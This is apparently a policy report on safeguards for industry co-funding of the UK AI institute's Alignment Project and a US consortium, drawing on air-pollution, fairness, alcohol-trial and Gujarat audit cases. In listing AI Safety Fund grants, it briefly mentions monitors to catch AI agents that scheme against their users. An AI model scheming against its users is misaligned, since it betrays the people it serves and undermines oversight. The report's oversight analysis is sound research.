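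The drug evidence applies more directly to the few Alignment Project grants that examine a backer's own methods, because a company that pays for a test of its own safety technique has the same interest in the result as a drug manufacturer that pays for a trial of its own drug. For the other grants, research on agendas is a better guide, and it suggests watching for topics that nobody funds. Even the tobacco comparison is imperfect, because the tobacco companies set up their own fund, whereas the UK institute wrote the Alignment Project's research questions before OpenAI joined.

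Having 16 backers may help less than it seems to. The evidence that shared funding goes with less favourable results comes from trials that each had several funders. If only one company signs the agreement for a grant, the researcher has one sponsor, however many others support the program.

The FDA is the closest parallel for a public body that relies on the companies it oversees, but it has far more power over them. A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the US without the FDA's approval, and it legally owes the agency a fee whatever the decision. The UK institute has no such power over AI companies, which supply models and donations voluntarily. Although industry funds about two thirds of the FDA's drug work, the agency may therefore be better able to deliver bad news than an AI institute whose testing budget is entirely public.

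The fees could still be a warning about co-funding. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* argues that they reduce Congress's incentive to fund the agency. If a government began to treat company contributions as a substitute for an institute's core budget, the institute would depend on industry money as the FDA does, but without the FDA's legal power. So far the British government has instead increased the UK institute's public funding.

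Even a bias as large as the one in medicine would be almost impossible to detect in the Alignment Project. Suppose half of all projects would normally reach findings that suit AI companies, and sponsorship multiplied this share by Cochrane's ratio of 1.27. Between seven and eight of the 12 or so projects that OpenAI's money could pay for would then reach such findings, instead of six. A difference of one or two projects could easily be chance, so published results that looked unbiased would be little evidence that funders had not influenced them.

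## Rules that keep funders away from decisions

Outsiders would struggle to detect a funder's influence in the results of a program as small as the Alignment Project, so the program needs rules that prevent that influence. Public bodies and researchers have tried such rules in work on air pollution, AI fairness and factory emissions, and a large trial of alcohol's effects on the heart collapsed because it lacked them.

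### Seven safeguards

When contributions are pooled without earmarks, they all go into one fund and no contributor chooses what its money supports. If the Alignment Project had worked this way, OpenAI's 21 percent of the money would have paid for 21 percent of every grant, or about £95,000 of an average £450,000 award, and no research team would have had OpenAI as its main sponsor. Pooling does not reduce the influence of a preference that all the funders share.

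A funder can also commit its money, ideally for several years, before anyone knows which projects will receive it. The funder then can't base the amount on which topics are chosen, or withdraw over an unwelcome result before the commitment ends. Officials who want a renewal may still try to please the funder as the end of the commitment approaches.

A cap on one funder's share limits what a program would lose if that funder left. Under a 20 percent cap, a company could give at most £1 for every £4 from everyone else. OpenAI's £5.6 million would have slightly exceeded the cap, so the UK institute would have had to turn down about £250,000 or raise another £1 million elsewhere. Five companies could still supply the whole fund, so a government worried about the industry's influence would also need to cap the companies' combined share.

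If selection is closed to funders, they don't score proposals, sit on the panel or read the applications. Under a recusal rule, a panel member with a tie to a funder or an applicant declares it and leaves the discussion of any proposal it affects. A program needs both rules, because a company with no vote could still have a director or a former employee on the panel.

Publishing the amounts and the agreements lets outsiders check that a program follows its other rules. Without the amounts, for example, they could not tell whether a funder has exceeded a cap.

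The last safeguard is a guaranteed right to publish. The funder may get a short, fixed period to point out errors or confidential information, but it can't veto a paper or delay it indefinitely. This rule guards against selective publication, which explained most of the sponsorship gap that Oostrom found in drug trials.

### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry chartered the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution. HEI typically receives "balanced funding" from the two (HEI, *HEI Sponsors*). The EPA's share was $25 million for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019).

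The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* says that independent experts select, oversee and review the research of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), while government, industry and other groups help guide its priorities. Sponsors therefore have a say in what HEI studies, but not in who does the research or whether it is sound. This protects HEI's results from sponsors' influence better than it protects its research agenda.

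Its best-known test concerned the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 people for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s, and found that mortality was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* reports that the EPA relied on that study and a larger one, covering 552,138 people, when it decided in 1997 to regulate fine particles. Tighter limits were expensive for industry, so it had a strong reason to question the science behind them.

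According to slides that the Health Effects Institute (HEI) presented to the National Academies, the EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis, and HEI organised one in which independent analysts had access to all the data. The report, published in 2000, reproduced the original results, and the link between fine particles and deaths held up under alternative methods. Vehicle makers had helped to fund HEI, and its reanalysis confirmed the evidence for a rule that many of them would have preferred to avoid.

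The case is good evidence that industry funding doesn't have to produce the answer industry wants. But HEI picked it as an example of its own work, so it may not be typical. The funders also had different aims, the EPA to defend a rule and the companies to avoid costs, so each was likely to notice if HEI leaned towards the other. The Alignment Project has less of this protection, because the British government and the AI companies both want people to adopt AI.

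Access to the data mattered as much as the funding. Critics of the original study didn't have to simply trust Harvard's results, because people outside Harvard had analyzed the same records. Outsiders can't do this for most of the UK institute's tests of AI models.

In 1986, when 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers were funding HEI alongside the EPA, Congress also asked its audit office, the GAO, to report on HEI's structure, internal controls and research quality (*Air Quality Standards*, 1986). Auditors with similar powers could read the Alignment Project's funding agreements even if the companies insisted on keeping them private.

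HEI later used the same arrangement for research on energy production, where the sponsors include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the EPA. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* says that all research is selected, overseen and reviewed "independently of HEI Energy's sponsors". The rule applies to the government as well as the companies, so the EPA doesn't review the work either.

### Amazon and the fairness program

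In 2019, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon announced a joint program of research on fairness in AI. An NSF official told Nextgov that each intended to give about $10 million over three years (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, 2021). The program made 21 grants in its first two rounds and 13 in its last, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website.

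NSF alone chose the grants. Under the rules in NSF (2021) for the final round, Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or receive the proposals. It saw only totals, such as the number of applications in each rating category. People who worked for Amazon could join a proposal only if their main job was elsewhere, such as at a university, and they joined through that job.

Applicants wrote a single budget without knowing how NSF and Amazon would divide it. After the selection, the funders told the winners who would pay for what, and Amazon paid its part through a separate contract or gift. Because the funders intended to support every winning project jointly, Amazon couldn't pay only for the ones it liked.

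Once the research began, Amazon could require progress reports, calls and site visits, and it received a free licence to any invention, much as the Alignment Project's funders do. But NSF told researchers not to give Amazon anything they didn't intend to make public, and Amazon's staff could advise a project only with the researchers' consent. Amazon also had no formal way to block a finding it disliked. The researchers had to publish all their results promptly, although they could delay releasing data and software that described an invention while they applied for a patent.

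The program was less open about money. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that NSF's online award records show only NSF's share of each budget. Someone looking up a grant in those records would learn that Amazon had contributed but not how much.

#### What the critics said

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected to the program soon after it opened. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), he argued that organisations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded" and that industry money would corrupt the process. He cited other attempts by technology companies to shape the debate, including Facebook's funding of an AI ethics centre in Munich. Instead, he wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers. The Intercept (2019) also included the program in a critical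 account of industry ethics initiatives, alongside projects from Microsoft, Google and IBM.

NSF replied that Amazon had no role in choosing proposals and that the results would be open. This answers the charge that Amazon could reward its friends, but not Benkler's further concern about companies influencing which questions count as AI ethics.

The wording of the call gives that concern some support. NSF and Amazon wanted the research to contribute to AI systems that people would "readily" accept, and every project had to show computational innovation and have a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. A legal scholar asking whether the police should use face recognition at all would have struggled to lead a project. However, NSF's computing staff might well have written the same call without Amazon, and no public document shows that the company asked for this wording.

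The Brookings Institution commentary *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* notes the same emphasis on acceptance but finds no reason to think that Amazon compromised NSF's independence. None of the grant holders contacted for the commentary had concerns about the selection. However, grant winners are the least likely to complain about how NSF chose them, and the commentary discloses that both NSF and Amazon donate to Brookings. The list of projects is stronger evidence of independence. One project tested whether ordinary users could pool their data to find out if an online AI system was discriminating against them, which a large online retailer would not obviously choose to fund.

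### The alcohol trial

A trial meant to test whether one alcoholic drink a day protects the heart went wrong years before it enrolled anyone. It was designed to randomly assign people to have one drink a day or none. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned to provide $20 million. Private donors, including Heineken, Diageo and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, were to give $67.7 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

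The trial's researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, examined the e-mails that followed, which NIH later released. An industry-backed organisation collected comments from the drinks companies and arranged calls with the officials and scientists. The companies discussed almost every part of the design:

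- whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, and whether to exclude women with a family history of it
- how many people to enrol, and in which countries
- how to monitor participants' safety
- how the researchers would communicate a negative result

One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. The companies expected the study to show the "J curve", the theory that light drinkers are healthier than both abstainers and heavy drinkers, "in all its glory". In 2015, three years before the trial began, NIAAA staff and the scientists discussed telling the industry that an important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe", Scientific American reported.

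When NIH investigated, its reviewers found that the trial had too few participants and too little follow-up to assess cancer properly. The main measure of success also left out heart failure. The trial could therefore have found benefits while missing harms. NIH ended it in June 2018, after enrolling 105 people. The investigators concluded that the way officials had raised the money "casts doubt" on whether anyone would believe the results, according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (2018).

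Kenneth Mukamal, the lead investigator, defended the design. He told the Associated Press (2018) that it had received "no input or direction whatsoever from private sponsors" and that the sponsors had had no contact with the study's staff since the trial began. The claim about contact may be true, but the e-mails date from 2013 to 2015, before the design was settled, and are hard to reconcile with his claim that sponsors had no input.

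Mitchell and colleagues attribute the study's bias to officials, researchers and companies together. They don't trace any particular flaw to a particular company's request, and the companies may not have needed to demand anything. Officials accepted that the study was unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so they and the researchers had to offer a design that the industry would want to fund.

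A ban on contact after the gift would have come too late, because the conversations had already taken place. Sending the drinks companies' money through a separate charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, came too late for the same reason. Renaissance Philanthropy's help with OpenAI's grant is therefore not a safeguard in itself, and a new foundation for NIST wouldn't be one either.

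The Alignment Project followed a safer order, since the institute published its research questions and reviewed the proposals before OpenAI announced its funding. The risk would return if officials sought donors for a new round while still writing its questions. They could reduce it by publishing the questions first and keeping a public record of their meetings with potential donors. Such a record would also reveal other favours. The drinks industry, for example, used its access to obtain a list of attendees at a research symposium and to complain about an unrelated grant.

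### Auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing who pays can change what people report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain industrial plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings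 were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false readings by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. The change in incentives therefore mattered more than any difference in auditors' honesty.

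Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate is somewhat fragile because it depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the effect of those readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was clear only for water pollution.

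The experiment introduced all the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the pool. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues also thought a pool would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

The money in the pool came from the study's funds, not from the plants, so the experiment doesn't show how auditors would behave if the companies they inspected jointly funded the pool and could threaten to stop paying. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped finance the study, lists improvements to Gujarat's audit system among the study's effects.

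The UK institute already avoids the worst feature of the old system, since tested firms don't pay for their tests, but it has no equivalent of the engineers' visits. Another country's institute could retest a random fifth of the 30 or more models that the UK institute has examined, which would be only about six. The original testers wouldn't know in advance which models would be retested, so they would have a reason to be accurate every time.

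But the companies would have to let the second team in. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could lose its electricity for not filing an audit, around three in ten plants filed none in a given year, although some of these had closed or were exempt. Better incentives for auditors don't help if they can't get access to the plant or the AI model.

### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have also pooled money without a government in charge. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several philanthropic donors. The four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

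A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, first managed the AI Safety Fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The companies' own association now runs a fund meant to support independent research on their products, which matters even if nobody planned it. An outside manager protects a program only while that manager is in place, so the funding agreement should require an independent replacement if the manager leaves.

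The Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. It named the winners but didn't say how much each grant was worth or how much each funder contributed. It described the selection only as a "rigorous review process", so readers can't tell whether the companies chose the projects.

Several of the grants are useful to the public. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users. Companies can use such tools too. But judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects examines how AI companies behave, and the same is true of the ten Alignment Project grants that recipients and funders have described. Funding from several rival companies doesn't protect research on a subject they would all rather avoid, as was the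 case with the tobacco companies' research fund.

The main advantage of having government lead the Alignment Project is that ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, while the Forum has no duty to answer to the public. So far this has helped less than it could. The British government has published more than the Forum about how it chose projects, but hardly more about who gave what.

### What strict rules would cost

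Some companies may give less, or nothing, if they have no say in how a program spends their money, but the evidence suggests that others would still pay. Amazon put up about half the cost of the fairness program without a vote on proposals, and vehicle makers have supported HEI since 1980. OpenAI says that its grant did not influence the Alignment Project's selection process, so it should lose nothing under a rule that bars such influence.

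Those companies had reasons to give that didn't depend on choosing projects. Amazon gained public goodwill and free use of any inventions, and vehicle makers gained evidence their critics would accept. The drinks companies wanted a particular answer, so strict rules would probably have driven them away, but a public body can do without donors that leave when they can't influence the result.

Researchers would still lose out if programs refused funders' money. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project might have funded 48 teams instead of 60. The government could have made up the difference, but ministers might have preferred to spend the money on something else. Refusing money from the drinks industry would probably have meant no alcohol trial. The trial's question remains unanswered, and an NIH official told the Associated Press that "it would not be an easy study to conduct".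 Taking the money also turned out badly, because the NIAAA had spent $4 million on the trial by the time it ended with no usable result.

A program that keeps funders out of selection loses expertise as well as money. An engineer at an AI company may know that a proposed experiment can't work on current models, or that the company has already tried it. NSF found a reasonable compromise: it kept Amazon out of the selection but let Amazon researchers advise winners who asked for help. Companies may also be more likely to use research they have followed from the start, according to the Brookings commentary.

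Other safeguards have drawbacks too. A cap can force a program to turn away a willing donor because the rest are slow to pay, and publishing every amount may put off donors who value their privacy. Some charities can't give without an earmark, but the program could publish the restriction before the competition opens, as Canada did. Independent checking costs money. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, nearly double the 24,000 that plants under the old system reported paying. Part of the difference arose because the cheaper auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

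### How the two programs score

The table compares the Alignment Project and the US consortium against the seven safeguards. "Undisclosed" means that the public documents don't show whether a program meets the safeguard, so it may have a good rule that outsiders can't see.

OpenAI fails the test of committing before projects are known because it joined late, though joining late also left it little chance to influence the research questions. The consortium awards no grants, so its score in the selection row is based on who decides the content of its work. NIST has the final say, but members help write the drafts. Excluding them from drafting would defeat the purpose of the consortium, which exists to collect their expertise. Publishing the meeting records would be a more realistic safeguard.

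| Safeguard | Alignment Project | US consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling without earmarks | Not met. Davidson's 2025 report says Canada's money was only for Canadian research | Undisclosed. The 2023 model agreement lets members pay more than the fee, but NIST has published no list of such payments or their purposes |
| Commitment before projects are known | Not met. OpenAI's February 2026 announcement refers to projects that experts had already vetted | Not met. NIST described the task groups in its 2026 announcement before new members joined |
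| Cap on one funder's share | Undisclosed. The August 2025 guidance from UK AISI mentions no cap | Undisclosed. The 2023 model agreement sets a minimum payment, and larger ones are not public |
| Selection closed to funders | Not met. The same guidance from UK AISI lets each funder score proposals by its own criteria | Not met. Under the 2023 model agreement, members sit on the working groups, although NIST can overrule them |
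| Recusal | Undisclosed. The institute's 2025 answers to applicants say only that it will consider conflicts of interest | Undisclosed. FedScoop found no public meeting records that would show who stepped aside |
| Published amounts and agreements | Not met. The project's website names 16 backers, 12 of which have published no amount | Met for the standard fee and contract, in the 2023 model agreement. Undisclosed for larger payments |
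| Guaranteed right to publish | Not met. The institute's 2025 answers say restrictions depend on the project and its funder | Not met. NIST's July 2026 guidance requires members to submit opinion pieces for clearance |
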